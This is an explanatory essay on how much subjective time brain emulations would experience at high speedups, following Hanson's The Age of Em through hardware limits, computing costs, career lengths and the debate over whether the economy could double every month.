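# Subjective time for fast digital minds: careers, reaction distances, bodies and days at a thousandfold speedup

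## Brain emulations, the speedup factor and the two clocks

A brain emulation is a computer process that reproduces the signals of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation could in principle run faster or slower than the brain it copies. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016), who calls emulations "ems", asks among other things what life would be like for one that ran a thousand times faster. He estimates that its natural body would be about a millimetre tall, and that it could meet comfortably in virtual reality only with minds less than 15 kilometres away. It would have close to three years of thinking time in each calendar day. Hanson's book is the main source for figures of this kind.

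### What an emulation is

The usual proposal for emulating a brain comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Someone scans a brain in fine detail, software turns the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and a computer runs the model. This requires a good enough scanner, mathematical descriptions of how each kind of brain cell responds to its inputs, and a very large computer. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, lists the same three requirements.

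The recipe requires knowing what the brain's parts are and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Thinking should then follow, even if no one has a theory of intelligence. The recipe also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail coarser than atoms, the finer physics stops mattering to what the brain does, so a model can leave it out. If no such level exists, they concede, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most of the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford guessed that the level lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of cells.

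An emulation also goes through the same internal causes as the original brain, rather than only imitating its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because it has learned only the patterns of the text. The report calls such a model a simulation. An emulation would either find the memory or find it missing.

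Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. Whole-brain models of the fruit fly now predict some of the neural activity behind feeding and grooming. But the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the connections between neurons) is about a cubic millimetre, Zanichelli and colleagues report, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They estimated its large-scale wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, drew the strengths and delays of the connections at random, and left out plasticity, the change in synapses by which a brain learns, so the model matches a human brain in size but doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. Schons, in *Building Brains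 on a Computer*, expects the first human emulation within decades but rules out the next few years.

### Why its speed is a setting

Chemistry determines how fast a biological brain runs. Channels in the cell membrane open and close, charge leaks away, and transmitter molecules drift across synapses at rates that nobody can increase tenfold. An emulation represents these processes as numbers, which a computer can update as fast as its hardware allows.

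Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition makes this plain. They write the evolution of a system as

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

where x(t) is the state of the system at step t, I is the input it receives, and f is the rule that turns one state into the next. An emulation has the same rule f as the brain. The letter t only counts steps, and the equation is silent on how long the machine takes over each of them, which is why their test for a successful emulation is that it behaves like the original "possibly with a speed difference".

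Suppose each step of an emulation represents a millisecond of brain activity. If the computer takes a millisecond to finish each step, the emulation runs at the speed of a biological brain. If it takes a microsecond, the emulation runs a thousand times faster, and if it takes a second, a thousand times slower. The mental history is the same in all three cases.

Existing models of neurons already run at very different speeds. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) used analog circuits on a silicon wafer to model a scaled-down patch of cortex with 7,712 neurons, and ran it 10,000 times faster than biology. In 53 minutes the network went through more than a year of biological time. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes a later chip in the same family, which has 512 neurons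 and runs a thousand times faster than biology, the speed in Hanson's favourite example. Very large models run slower than real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports 65 seconds of computing for every second of activity among 86 billion simplified neurons, and Schons puts what appears to be the same team's model at 1/120th of real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) mentions a run of 65 billion neurons on an IBM supercomputer that was 388 times slower than real time. These speeds depend on the hardware as well as the model. None of these networks is a mind, and how fast a complete emulation could run is a separate engineering question.

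### The conversion

The speedup factor, k, is the number of times faster than a biological brain an emulation runs. It is the biological time that one step represents, divided by the time the machine takes to compute that step. Clock time is what an ordinary clock beside the hardware measures. Subjective time is the time a biological brain would need for the same mental processing. If a machine completes a thousand steps in some stretch of clock time, and each step stands for k times as much biological time as it took to compute, then the whole stretch stands for k times its own length:

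**subjective time = k × clock time**

Hanson uses metric prefixes to name emulations by speed, so one at k = 1,000 is a kilo-em and one at k = 1/1,000 is a milli-em.

| Speedup factor k | One clock second becomes | One clock day becomes | A subjective year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (milli-em) | 1 millisecond | 86.4 seconds | 1,000 years |
| 1 (human speed) | 1 second | 1 day | 1 year |
| 16 | 16 seconds | 16 days | 22.8 days |
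| 256 | 4.3 minutes | 256 days | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 (kilo-em) | 16.7 minutes | 2.74 years | 8.8 hours |
| 4,096 | 68 minutes | 11.2 years | 2.1 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 2,738 years | 32 seconds |

The middle columns give the same calculation in different units. A clock day is always k subjective days, so at k = 1,000 it is 1,000 subjective days, or 2.74 years. Reason's review says that a kilo-em would live through more than three years in a day, which is slightly too high. One can also solve the formula for k to find the speed that a scenario needs. Scott Alexander, reviewing Hanson's book on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagines an emulation that lives a century in a week. A century is about 5,200 weeks, so k must be about 5,200.

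An emulation's speed can change during its life, in which case its subjective time is the sum of each stretch of clock time multiplied by the value of k during that stretch. Alexander describes an employer who runs a worker at human speed during working hours and at k = 1,000 during a holiday, so that the worker experiences a full week off but returns to work after ten minutes of clock time. An emulation's subjective age can therefore differ greatly from the number of years since someone switched it on.

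### What the definition fixes and what it leaves open

Two emulations of the same brain that start in the same state and receive the same inputs go through the same sequence of mental steps, even if they run at different speeds. This is only approximately true, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences can grow. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original under the same noise.

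The condition about inputs matters more. In the equation above, the input arrives step by step. A kilo-em in a virtual room that also runs at k = 1,000 receives sights and sounds at the normal rate relative to its thoughts, and its morning unfolds as a human's would. If the same emulation watches a wall clock through a camera, it waits nearly 17 subjective minutes for the second hand to tick. Its rule of change is still the human one, but it is having an experience no human has had, and it will think different thoughts. Most of the strange consequences of speed come from this mismatch between a fast mind and a world running at normal speed.

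"Subjective" here refers to an amount of processing, measured by how long a biological brain would take to do it. The definition doesn't settle whether a kilo-em's clock day also feels like 2.74 years, a question on which theories of felt duration disagree, or whether it feels like anything at all. Sandberg and Bostrom use separate criteria for an emulation that behaves like a particular individual and an emulation that has conscious experience, and they leave the second unexamined. Hanson's book may be less careful about this distinction. His friend and colleague Bryan Caplan complained at Econlib (2016) that its whole analysis tacitly treats emulations as being just as human as its readers. The formula doesn't depend on that assumption and would hold even for an emulation with no inner life.

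### Four things that are easy to mistake for speed

Speeding up a mind gives it more time to think but doesn't improve its abilities. If an average chess player has three minutes for a game, her emulation at k = 1,000 has fifty subjective hours for the same moves. It will surely play better than she does in three minutes, but no better than she would with fifty hours and the patience to use them. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise emulations usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks, so a fast emulation in his scenario is still a recognisable person with human limits.

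An emulation is data, so whoever holds the data can copy it. A thousand copies at human speed and a single emulation at k = 1,000 each produce a thousand subjective days of thought per clock day. They would also cost about the same to run, on Hanson's assumption that hardware cost rises in proportion to speed. The copies suit work that can be divided among them, such as marking a thousand exam scripts in a day. The single fast emulation could nearly finish a three-year apprenticeship in that day, but the copies could not, because each would live through only one day of it and the later lessons build on the earlier ones.

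**Felt duration.** A patient who waits twenty minutes for a test result may feel that an hour has passed, but her subjective time, in the sense used here, was twenty minutes because her neurons ran at their usual pace (k = 1). A kilo-em could also be bored or absorbed, so the 16.7 minutes it gets from a clock second might seem long or short to it.

Relativistic time dilation slows everything aboard a ship together, relative to Earth. An astronaut travelling at 99.99995 percent of the speed of light would age one year while a thousand years passed on Earth, and her wristwatch would also record one year. An emulation's speedup affects only its thinking, so its subjective time differs from the time on a clock beside it. While that clock counts one day, a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, does 2.74 years of thinking because the machine spends less time on each thought.

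### Hanson's scenario and its assumptions

*The Age of Em* appeared in 2016, with a revised and longer edition in 2018. Hanson assumes that emulations have become cheap to make, then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields to a world with them. When he has to choose a number, he takes either the most likely value or one that is simple to reason with, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. The result is a single detailed scenario in which emulations replace humans in most jobs and the economy doubles every few weeks.

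He also assumes that emulations will arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. Judging by the rate of progress he saw, he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated workers. In 2026 this looks unlikely. By Schons's estimate, human emulation is still decades away, while language models that copy nothing of the brain's architecture already write and converse much as people do. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulations would help keep advanced AI in line with human values, but AI has developed so quickly that he is now less sure they will. Nobody can show that the original assumption is false, because "halfway" has no agreed measure, but I doubt many forecasters would adopt it now.

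Hanson has instead become more confident. In the book, he gave at least a 5 percent unconditional chance that its analysis would prove a useful guide (Alexander's review quotes 10 percent). He raised the figure to 80 percent in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues there that other software will improve gradually, with no single invention that overtakes the human mind at every task at once, and that the scenario would stay relevant even if emulations earned only a tenth of world income. He offers to bet on a claim about the period after emulations come to cost no more than a median human worker, so the claim is little help in judging whether they will arrive before other machines can do the same jobs.

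The scaling results do not depend on the order of arrival. The distance light travels in a thousandth of a human reaction time and the number of years in a thousand days would be the same for a lone emulation in a world where other machines did all the work. Hanson's forecasts about wages, or about which speeds would be common, do depend on his economics.

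## How fast an emulation could run and what speed costs

Hardware, rather than the formula for k, limits how large k can be. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that speedups of at least a million seem feasible, and that an emulation's running cost should be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range.

### The argument for a million

Hanson compares brains with electronics on two counts: how fast signals travel, and how long it takes to work out whether a neuron fires.

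Nerve fibres carry signals at about 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second, which is 300 million times as fast as the slowest fibres and a little over a million times as fast as the fastest. The smaller ratio sets the limit, because an emulation has to preserve the relative timing of all its signals, including those that travel fastest in a brain. So the wiring of a brain-sized machine would allow a speedup of about a million times, and a bigger machine would have a proportionally lower limit.

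A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs. The fastest circuits that Hanson cites switch in one and a half trillionths of a second, over ten billion times faster, but a computer needs many such cycles to work out what one neuron does. If it needs 10,000, the calculation takes 15 billionths of a second, which is about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron. Hanson notes that quite complex programs fit into 10,000 cycles if they run in parallel, and concludes that a millionfold speedup is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

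Hanson's 10,000 cycles are an assumption, which can be compared with what a real program needs. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated the field's standard test network, which represents the roughly 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortex. On four Graphcore IPUs, commercial chips designed for machine learning, it ran 22.7 times faster than biology, a record for this network. These chips run at 1.85 billion cycles a second, so each cycle lasts about 360 times as long as Hanson's. The program also advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and spends about 8,000 cycles on each, so it needs 1.6 million cycles to simulate 20 milliseconds of brain activity, about 160 times Hanson's allowance. The product of these two factors accounts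 for the whole gap between his speedup of 1.3 million and the measured 22.7.

Better engineering could close part of that gap. For example, each core of the machine simulates about 13 neurons and would have less to do if it simulated only one. But these neurons are about the simplest anyone uses (they add up their inputs and fire at a threshold), and updating them already takes less time than any other part of the program. Delivering spikes, the pulses by which neurons signal, to the right synapses takes the most time. A faster circuit doesn't help much if it spends its time waiting for data.

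### Why a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed

A brain works by running 86 billion slow neurons at once. If one processor can simulate a thousand of them in real time, 86 million processors can run the whole brain at k = 1. If the owner doubles the number of processors and gives each one 500 neurons, every step takes half as long and the emulation runs at k = 2. The owner can keep dividing the work until each neuron has its own processor, and perhaps further, since a neuron's work can be split among its synapses.

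Let C be the cost of the computing for one hour at human speed. At speedup k, a clock hour costs C × k. But a subjective hour takes only 1/k of a clock hour, so its cost is

**(C × k) × (1/k) = C**

and k drops out. A week of an emulation's thought costs the same whether it takes a week or, at k = 1,000, ten minutes. Someone in a hurry pays no premium.

Energy figures for the test network fit this fairly well. Schöfmann's chips used 13 billionths of a joule for each synaptic event, the delivery of one spike to one synapse. Schöfmann and colleagues report that a single programmable chip running the same network at only 1.3 times real time used 9 billionths. Schöfmann's machine was eighteen times faster and used about 1.4 times as much energy per event. The two measurements don't cover quite the same components, so the comparison is rough.

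Hanson uses "top cheap" to mean the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. Beyond it, the owner can't divide the work any further and has to make each processor faster. Faster circuits generally use more energy per operation and need better cooling, so a 1 percent gain in speed raises the cost by more than 1 percent. This extra cost grows without limit as the emulation approaches the fastest speed that physics permits, which Hanson has guessed is a speedup of perhaps a billion.

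Energy limits the speed well before that. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses, each active once a second, and each event takes the 13 billionths of a joule that Schöfmann's chips need, the emulation draws 1.3 megawatts at human speed. At k = 1,000 it draws 1.3 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and at k = 1,000,000, 1.3 terawatts, more than a third of the electricity the world uses. The energy per subjective hour is the same in all three cases, but at the highest speed the power supply has to deliver it, and the cooling system has to remove the heat, in less than four thousandths of a second.

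Brains do the same job with much less energy. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of a decade of work on the test network, puts the brain's energy use at between 19 and 760 millionths of a billionth of a joule per synaptic event, which is 17,000 to 700,000 times less than the chips use. With hardware as efficient as a brain, an emulation at a million times human speed would draw between 2 and 76 megawatts. A data centre could supply that, though getting that much heat out of a machine the size of a brain would be a separate problem. Hanson's condition that energy and cooling be cheap is therefore demanding. Present hardware doesn't come close to meeting it at a million times human speed, and even a thousand times would be extremely expensive.

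### Why slowing down stops saving money

A stored mind takes up memory however slowly it runs. If M is the cost of storing it for an hour, the full bill is:

- cost per clock hour = M + C × k
- cost per subjective hour = C + M/k

At high speeds, the storage cost M is a small part of the total. As the speed k falls, the computing cost falls with it while the storage cost stays the same, and the two are equal at k = M/C. Halving the speed from there saves only a quarter of the total, and each further halving saves less, so an owner who wants to keep an emulation running cheaply has little reason to go much slower than M/C.

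To find this point, Hanson asked the research group AI Impacts for figures on the brain's memory and computing capacity. Grace (2015) reports in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that he estimated the slowest useful emulations would run at between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. Hanson assumed that the prices of computing and memory would keep falling at similar rates, so the ratio between them would be roughly the same in a few decades. At the middle estimate, a thousand years would pass in about three subjective seconds, and an emulation that had run since the beginning of the universe would have lived for a little over a year. Grace writes that at the fastest speed in the range it would have lived for a thousand years, but 13.8 billion years divided by a million is nearly 14,000.

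More recent hardware estimates suggest a much higher floor. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and between 1 and 3 petabytes of memory. At ordinary cloud prices of $2 an hour for a GPU and $20 a month for a terabyte of storage, the computing would cost $40,000 an hour at human speed, and keeping 2 petabytes on disk would cost about $55 an hour. The two costs are equal at k of roughly 1/700, so a milli-em would already be below the speed at which slowing down further saves little. The owner could reach such speeds by keeping the emulation on disk and loading it onto shared processors for short bursts.

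This floor would fall if storage became cheaper relative to computing, or if neurons turned out to need more computing than simple models assume. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite the 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human brain. Schons's figure is about 10¹⁹. If the true figure were a thousand times higher than that and the memory stayed the same, the floor would drop to about 1/700,000. It would have to drop by a further factor of about 14,000 to reach Hanson's middle estimate.

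### The data-traffic objection

Each neuron sends spikes to thousands of others, so spreading a brain over more processors means that more spikes have to travel between machines. The argument for proportional cost does not include this traffic, since it treats the processors as independent.

On the pessimistic assumption that every processor must receive all of the brain's traffic, doubling the speed doubles both the number of processors and the rate at which each must receive data, so total traffic grows with the square of the speedup. A thousandfold speedup would need a million times the traffic. The links between processors would fill up after a modest speedup, and adding more hardware would then increase the congestion.

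The human-scale model mentioned in the last section needs about a minute or more for each second of brain activity, mainly because its GPUs wait for messages from one another, according to Schons. *Digital Twin Brain* also reports that memory and communication limit speed more than raw computation does. Schöfmann and colleagues provide the clearest test, having run their network on both four and eight chips. The speedup was 22.7 with four chips and at best 15.6 with eight. Because the larger setup used twice as many chips and ran at about two-thirds of the speed, each subjective hour took nearly three times as much chip time.

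Delay is a problem even when the messages are small. The test network advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and its shortest connections deliver a spike one step later, so the processors must exchange spikes at every step. At k = 100, a step lasts one microsecond. Senk and colleagues point out that a message takes 5 microseconds to arrive over an older high-speed network link, which is longer than the step itself, and half a microsecond over a modern one, which leaves little time for anything else. Starting programs on a GPU adds further delay. One popular simulator starts four small programs in each step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so it can't run much faster than ten times real time, however fast the GPU calculates.

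There is a good reply to the pessimistic version of the objection. Brains are physical objects, and signals cross them slowly, by passing through the tissue in between. So imagine cutting a brain into small cubes, one per processor, with each processor connected only to its neighbours. At speedup k there are k times as many cubes as at human speed. Each has 1/k of the volume, and its surface is smaller by a factor of k^(2/3). Signals cross that surface k times as often, so the traffic at each processor grows as

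k × k^(−2/3) = k^(1/3)

which is a factor of 10 at k = 1,000 and 100 at k = 1,000,000. This is still a burden, and it means that communication eventually costs more than computation, but it is nothing like k².

The reply depends on how local the brain's connections are. Connections within the test network's square millimetre are random, so it has no neighbourhoods to exploit, but a whole brain does. Feng and colleagues ran a brain model on a Chinese supercomputer in which connections are far denser within small regions than between them. When they spread the model over four times as many machines (from 4,608 to 18,432), it ran nearly 3.8 times as fast, which is close to Hanson's assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed. When they ran half a brain on the same machines, the last doubling of the hardware made the model only about 1.5 times as fast, because each machine had too little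 computing left to do while it waited for messages.

Long connections also have long delays, which give a simulator more time to deliver each spike. A spike in Feng's model has on average 76 steps before it has to take effect, and the program uses that interval to send it early. If those steps last 0.1 milliseconds, as in the test network, then at k = 1,000 an average message has 7.6 microseconds to arrive, many times what a modern link needs. Only neurons with very short delays between them would have to share a chip.

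The objection lowers the ceiling a long way for clusters of ordinary processors. According to Senk's review, they are unlikely to pass ten times real time without major progress in algorithms, but a hundred is plausible for purpose-built digital machines if chips keep shrinking. A thousand would need hardware with memory beside its processors and a layout that follows the brain's own. The analog chips described in the last section show that small networks can run at 1,000 or 10,000 times real time, because each neuron has its own circuit and doesn't have to wait for shared hardware. But these chips support far fewer connections. A recent one has 256 synapses for each neuron circuit, against an average of 3,880 per neuron in the test network, and by Schöfmann and colleagues' count the full network would need more than 2,000 such chips. A millionfold speedup would be a hundred times faster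 than the fastest of these analog networks, and only Hanson's extrapolation supports it.

### Where things stand in 2026

When researchers introduced the test network in 2014, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. By 2019 the simulation ran in real time, and it now runs at 22.7 times real time, an improvement of several thousandfold in twelve years. Researchers in the field are aiming for 100 times real time, because learning unfolds over hours and days and is hard to study near real time. Larger networks run much more slowly, as the table shows.

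| Network | Hardware | Speedup factor k |
|---|---|---|
| 7,712 neurons, scaled-down cortex | Analog silicon wafer | 10,000 |
| 77,000 neurons, full test network | 4 IPUs (2026) | 22.7 |
| The same | 35 programmable chips (2023) | 20 |
| The same | 1 consumer GPU (2023) | 3.7 |
| The same | 2 server nodes (2022) | 1.9 |
| 65 billion neurons | IBM supercomputer | 1/388 |
| 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | 14,012 GPUs | 1/65 to 1/120 |

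The speed in the last row depends on how active the brain is. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* gives a speed of 1/65 for neurons that fire seven times a second on average, and more spikes would mean more traffic. That model also has only about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Feng's newer model has twice as many synapses in total, but k can't be calculated from its published run times because they don't include the length of brain activity simulated.

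An emulation also could not use some of the methods that make Feng's model practical. The program saves memory by regenerating synapses from a random seed whenever it needs them, which together with a compressed index cuts memory use to 22 percent of what it would otherwise be. Regeneration works because the synapses are random and never change. An emulation of a particular person would have to store each synapse and update it as the person learned.

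Only estimates exist for a complete human emulation. Schons's 20,000 GPUs would still spend most of their time moving data. A more detailed estimate, posted on an online forum in 2026, calls for 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors or their equivalent and gives a top speed of about five times real time (k = 5). It assumes more realistic neurons and a program that updates synapses only when spikes reach them. Each of 20,000 processors would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need 11 microseconds to update them. At k = 5, each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for messages. At k = 10 it must finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the updates. Adding processors would cost more but allow higher speeds, until network delays became the limit.

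In that estimate, memory determines the number of processors. The owner needs about 20,000 of them to hold the brain in fast memory, even if it runs at human speed. Raising the speed from k = 1 to k = 5 on the same machines would add little to the bill beyond electricity, so the price of a subjective hour would fall from about $40,000 to about $8,000. On hardware like today's, then, the cost per subjective hour would fall as the emulation sped up, until the machine reached its limit. The cheapest way to run a mind would be to run it at full speed on the smallest machine that could hold it.

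Language models are not brain simulations, as Schons notes, so their steps don't represent any amount of brain time and the speedup factor k is undefined for them. People speak at two or three words a second, so a model that writes 250 words a second produces words about 100 times as fast, but this ratio doesn't measure how long a brain would need for the same processing.

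## How long a career lasts, and where the figure of a thousand comes from

If a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, an employer has little financial reason to prefer one speed to another. Hanson nevertheless expects a typical working emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human. He argues that at that speed, a career would end before the economy had changed much.

### Two questions about a career

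Suppose that a career always lasts the same subjective time, L. The clock time it takes then depends on the speed:

**clock length of a career = L / k**

The usual conversion gives the amount of subjective life that fits into a fixed stretch of clock time, T:

**subjective life = k × T**

An employer can work out how soon a newly trained worker will retire by dividing the career length in subjective years, L, by the speedup, k. An emulation that expects its industry to be obsolete in a month can multiply that time, T, by k to find how many subjective years of work it has left. Hanson's examples use a career of a hundred subjective years and speeds that are mostly powers of 16.

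| Speedup factor k | Clock time for a 100-year career | Subjective life in one clock month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 1 month |
| 16 | 6.25 years | 1.3 years |
| 256 | 4.7 months | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | 83 years |
| 4,096 | 8.9 days | 341 years |
| 16.8 million | 3.1 minutes | 1.4 million years |

The last speed is well above the million that Hanson argues is feasible. At a million, the career would take 53 minutes. A subjective century takes less than a second only above k = 3 billion, which is beyond even Hanson's guess at the physical limit. The careers lasting fractions of a second that Alexander's review mentions would therefore have to be much shorter than a subjective century.

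### Why a mind that does not wear out would retire

Hanson expects emulations to retire within a few subjective centuries, even though they have no bodies to wear out and software can run for as long as someone pays for the hardware. He regards brains as complex adaptive systems, which have many interlocking parts that change to fit their surroundings. He argues that as such a system adapts to one setting, it becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to another. In his blog post *Why Does Software Rot?*, he finds the same tendency in animal brains, software, product designs, species and single cells.

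He explains it by distinguishing architecture from content. Content is whatever one can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. For an accountant, a new client's name is content, while the habits of thought she has built over thirty years of practice are closer to architecture. An architecture becomes harder to change as more content grows up around it.

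An emulation can lose its job without getting worse at it, because it competes with younger minds. Emulations can store a copy of themselves every few subjective minutes, so the rival may be a copy of the same person saved at age thirty. If the job changes and the younger copy learns the new version faster, the employer will prefer the younger copy.

Human workers become less flexible as they age, but their brains deteriorate over the same years in which they gain experience, so it is hard to tell which causes the inflexibility. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) says he thinks much of the decline is physical. Neurons die, their connections degrade, hormones run low, and one in three people who reach 90 has dementia. An artificial mind would be unlikely to have these problems. An emulation would start with whatever damage the brain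 had at the time of the scan, but the damage need not spread. Lemire also gives an economic reason for inflexibility: people who already earn a living from what they know gain less by learning something new.

Older workers' reports fit the biological explanation fairly well. *The aging puzzle* (2019) describes research by Sebastian Baltes, who asked software developers how ageing had affected their work. They felt that their short-term memory had declined and that writing code had got harder. These are only self-reports, but a decline in short-term memory seems more likely to come from an ageing brain than from too much experience, so an emulation might avoid it. A letter in Inference adds that different abilities peak at different ages, and that the brain changes physically as people grow up.

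Biology can't explain everything, however. According to figures Alexander quotes from Hanson's book, painters who work experimentally, feeling their way towards a result, do their best work between the ages of 46 and 52, while painters who begin with a clear concept do theirs between 24 and 34. The two groups' brains presumably age at the same rate, so the gap of about twenty years must have some other cause. The experimental painters seem to benefit from experience for decades, so the figures don't show that experience does harm.

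Hanson's view also gets support from the old complaint that a discredited scientific theory disappears only when its supporters die. In *Can you think of exceptions?*, a comment thread on Hanson's blog, one reader calls this a loss of flexibility that biological ageing doesn't easily explain. Another reader thinks biology and incentives are enough to explain it. By sixty, a physicist has lost some working memory and energy, and most of what she has gained is knowledge that is useful only under the old theory. No human case can settle this, because nobody has had a century of experience with the neurons of a twenty-year-old.

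Code has no cells to die, so old software might seem a cleaner test. Lemire's main counterexample is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet. More than 14,000 programmers have contributed to its 20 million lines, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. They can keep changing it because it is built from modules, so someone can repair the sound driver without touching the rest. Lemire argues that if Hanson were right, the most heavily modified software should age fastest, but he believes the opposite is true.

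Hanson replied that such systems last because their core architecture suits a problem that has stayed the same, and that programmers start again from scratch when the problem changes enough. Lemire attributes much of this rewriting to young programmers, who find writing code more fun than reading it, but Hanson thinks it happens far too often for that to be the explanation. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, a 2025 podcast episode, he still maintains that reorganising a large program only delays the inevitable. He accepts that some systems keep improving, and gives the Earth's biosphere as an example in *Minds Almost Meeting*, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard. Neither he nor Lemire has a way to measure how old a program is in the relevant sense, so their examples can't settle the question.

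Even if Lemire is right about Linux, emulations may not benefit. A comment beneath his essay points out that programmers who maintain code for many years usually end up rewriting all of it, bit by bit. That requires people who understand the code. Nobody in Hanson's scenario could do the same for a brain, so an emulation would have to depend on whatever reorganising a brain does for itself. Brains do reorganise to some extent. While teaching his son, Lemire learned a better way to test for divisibility by seven, and he can now barely remember his old method. Nobody knows whether a brain could go on replacing its habits like this for three hundred years. Some loss of flexibility seems likely, but Hanson's figure for how long it takes is a guess.

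### Where the thousand comes from

An emulation that has become inflexible can still do its job if the job stays the same. Hanson therefore compares the length of a career with the doubling time, D, the clock time in which the economy doubles in size. He expects D to be about a month. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he explained that at about a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through a subjective century in one doubling, and would have to retire at about that point anyway. The speed at which a career exactly fills one doubling time is

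**k = L / D**

With L = 100 years and D = 1/12 of a year, k is 1,200. At k = 1,000, a month contains only 83 subjective years, but Hanson's inputs are too rough for that difference to matter. The choice of L matters more. He speaks of a century in the interview and a few centuries in the summary of his book, and fitting a 300-year career in one month would need k = 3,600.

At k = 16, the same hundred-year career takes 75 months, so the economy doubles 75 times before the career ends. After sixteen subjective years of work, one clock year has passed, and the economy is 4,096 times as large as when the worker started. Few skills would keep their value through that much growth. The worker would have to retrain repeatedly, and on Hanson's theory each retraining would be harder than the last.

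One career per doubling is a strict standard by human experience. Someone who works for forty years while the economy doubles every fifteen lives through 2.7 doublings. If emulations could cope with the same amount of change, a speed of 450 would be enough. A doubling might also change jobs less than one does today, because Hanson expects growth in his scenario to depend more on adding inputs, such as computers and workers, and less on innovation. If a city builds a second copy of every office, the skills people need there stay much the same.

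The argument gives a minimum speed but no maximum, since an emulation at k = 10,000 would see even less change during its career. Its career might also be longer. Hanson claims that minds become bad at adapting to new settings, but a mind whose setting hardly changes may have little need to adapt. His main reason for not going much faster than a thousand is that signal delays would start to interfere with dealings across a city.

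### The dispute over monthly doubling

Hanson's case for such rapid growth begins with labour. A factory can turn out machines quickly, but a new worker takes about two decades to grow up, and extra machines are of limited use without people to run them. If factories can also make workers, as computers that run emulations, then machines and workers can double together. Hanson does not think the speed of emulations would itself add much to growth. If it did, D would depend on k, and the doubling time alone would not be enough to calculate the speed.

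He estimates D in two ways. Bryan Caplan, who criticizes both at Econlib, quotes the book's example of a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Alexander's review quotes a similar figure for machine shops and factories, which need one to three months to produce machines equivalent to their own.

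Hanson bases his other estimate on past jumps in economic growth. The economy grew much faster after foragers took up farming, and much faster again after industry began. He calculates that if the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every week to every month. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he says that growth rates have twice jumped by more than a factor of fifty. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so a fiftyfold jump would cut the doubling time to 3.6 months. Cutting it to one month would take a 180-fold jump.

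Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules alone could prevent it, and that even the most permissive governments have many other regulations. Natural resources and good locations would also run short. If emulations were bad at even one essential task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace while everyone else waited. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate, and in a later post at Econlib he says the economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

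Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them, and his book is about what happens after that. He also thinks governments would have a strong motive to remove the obstacles, because a city or nation that grew this fast might soon dominate the world. In an exchange at Econlib (2016), Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", with more of them the faster the economy grows. He considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that emulations, if they arrive, lead to monthly doubling. He predicts that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him, though he has no survey to support this.

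Readers of Caplan's posts argued both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year, no matter how far technology advanced. Elias Hakansson argued that emulations need only hardware, electricity and connected buildings, all of which could plausibly double in a month. Bill Woolsey wondered what all this production would be for, and Hanson replied that it would mostly supply what emulations need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling.

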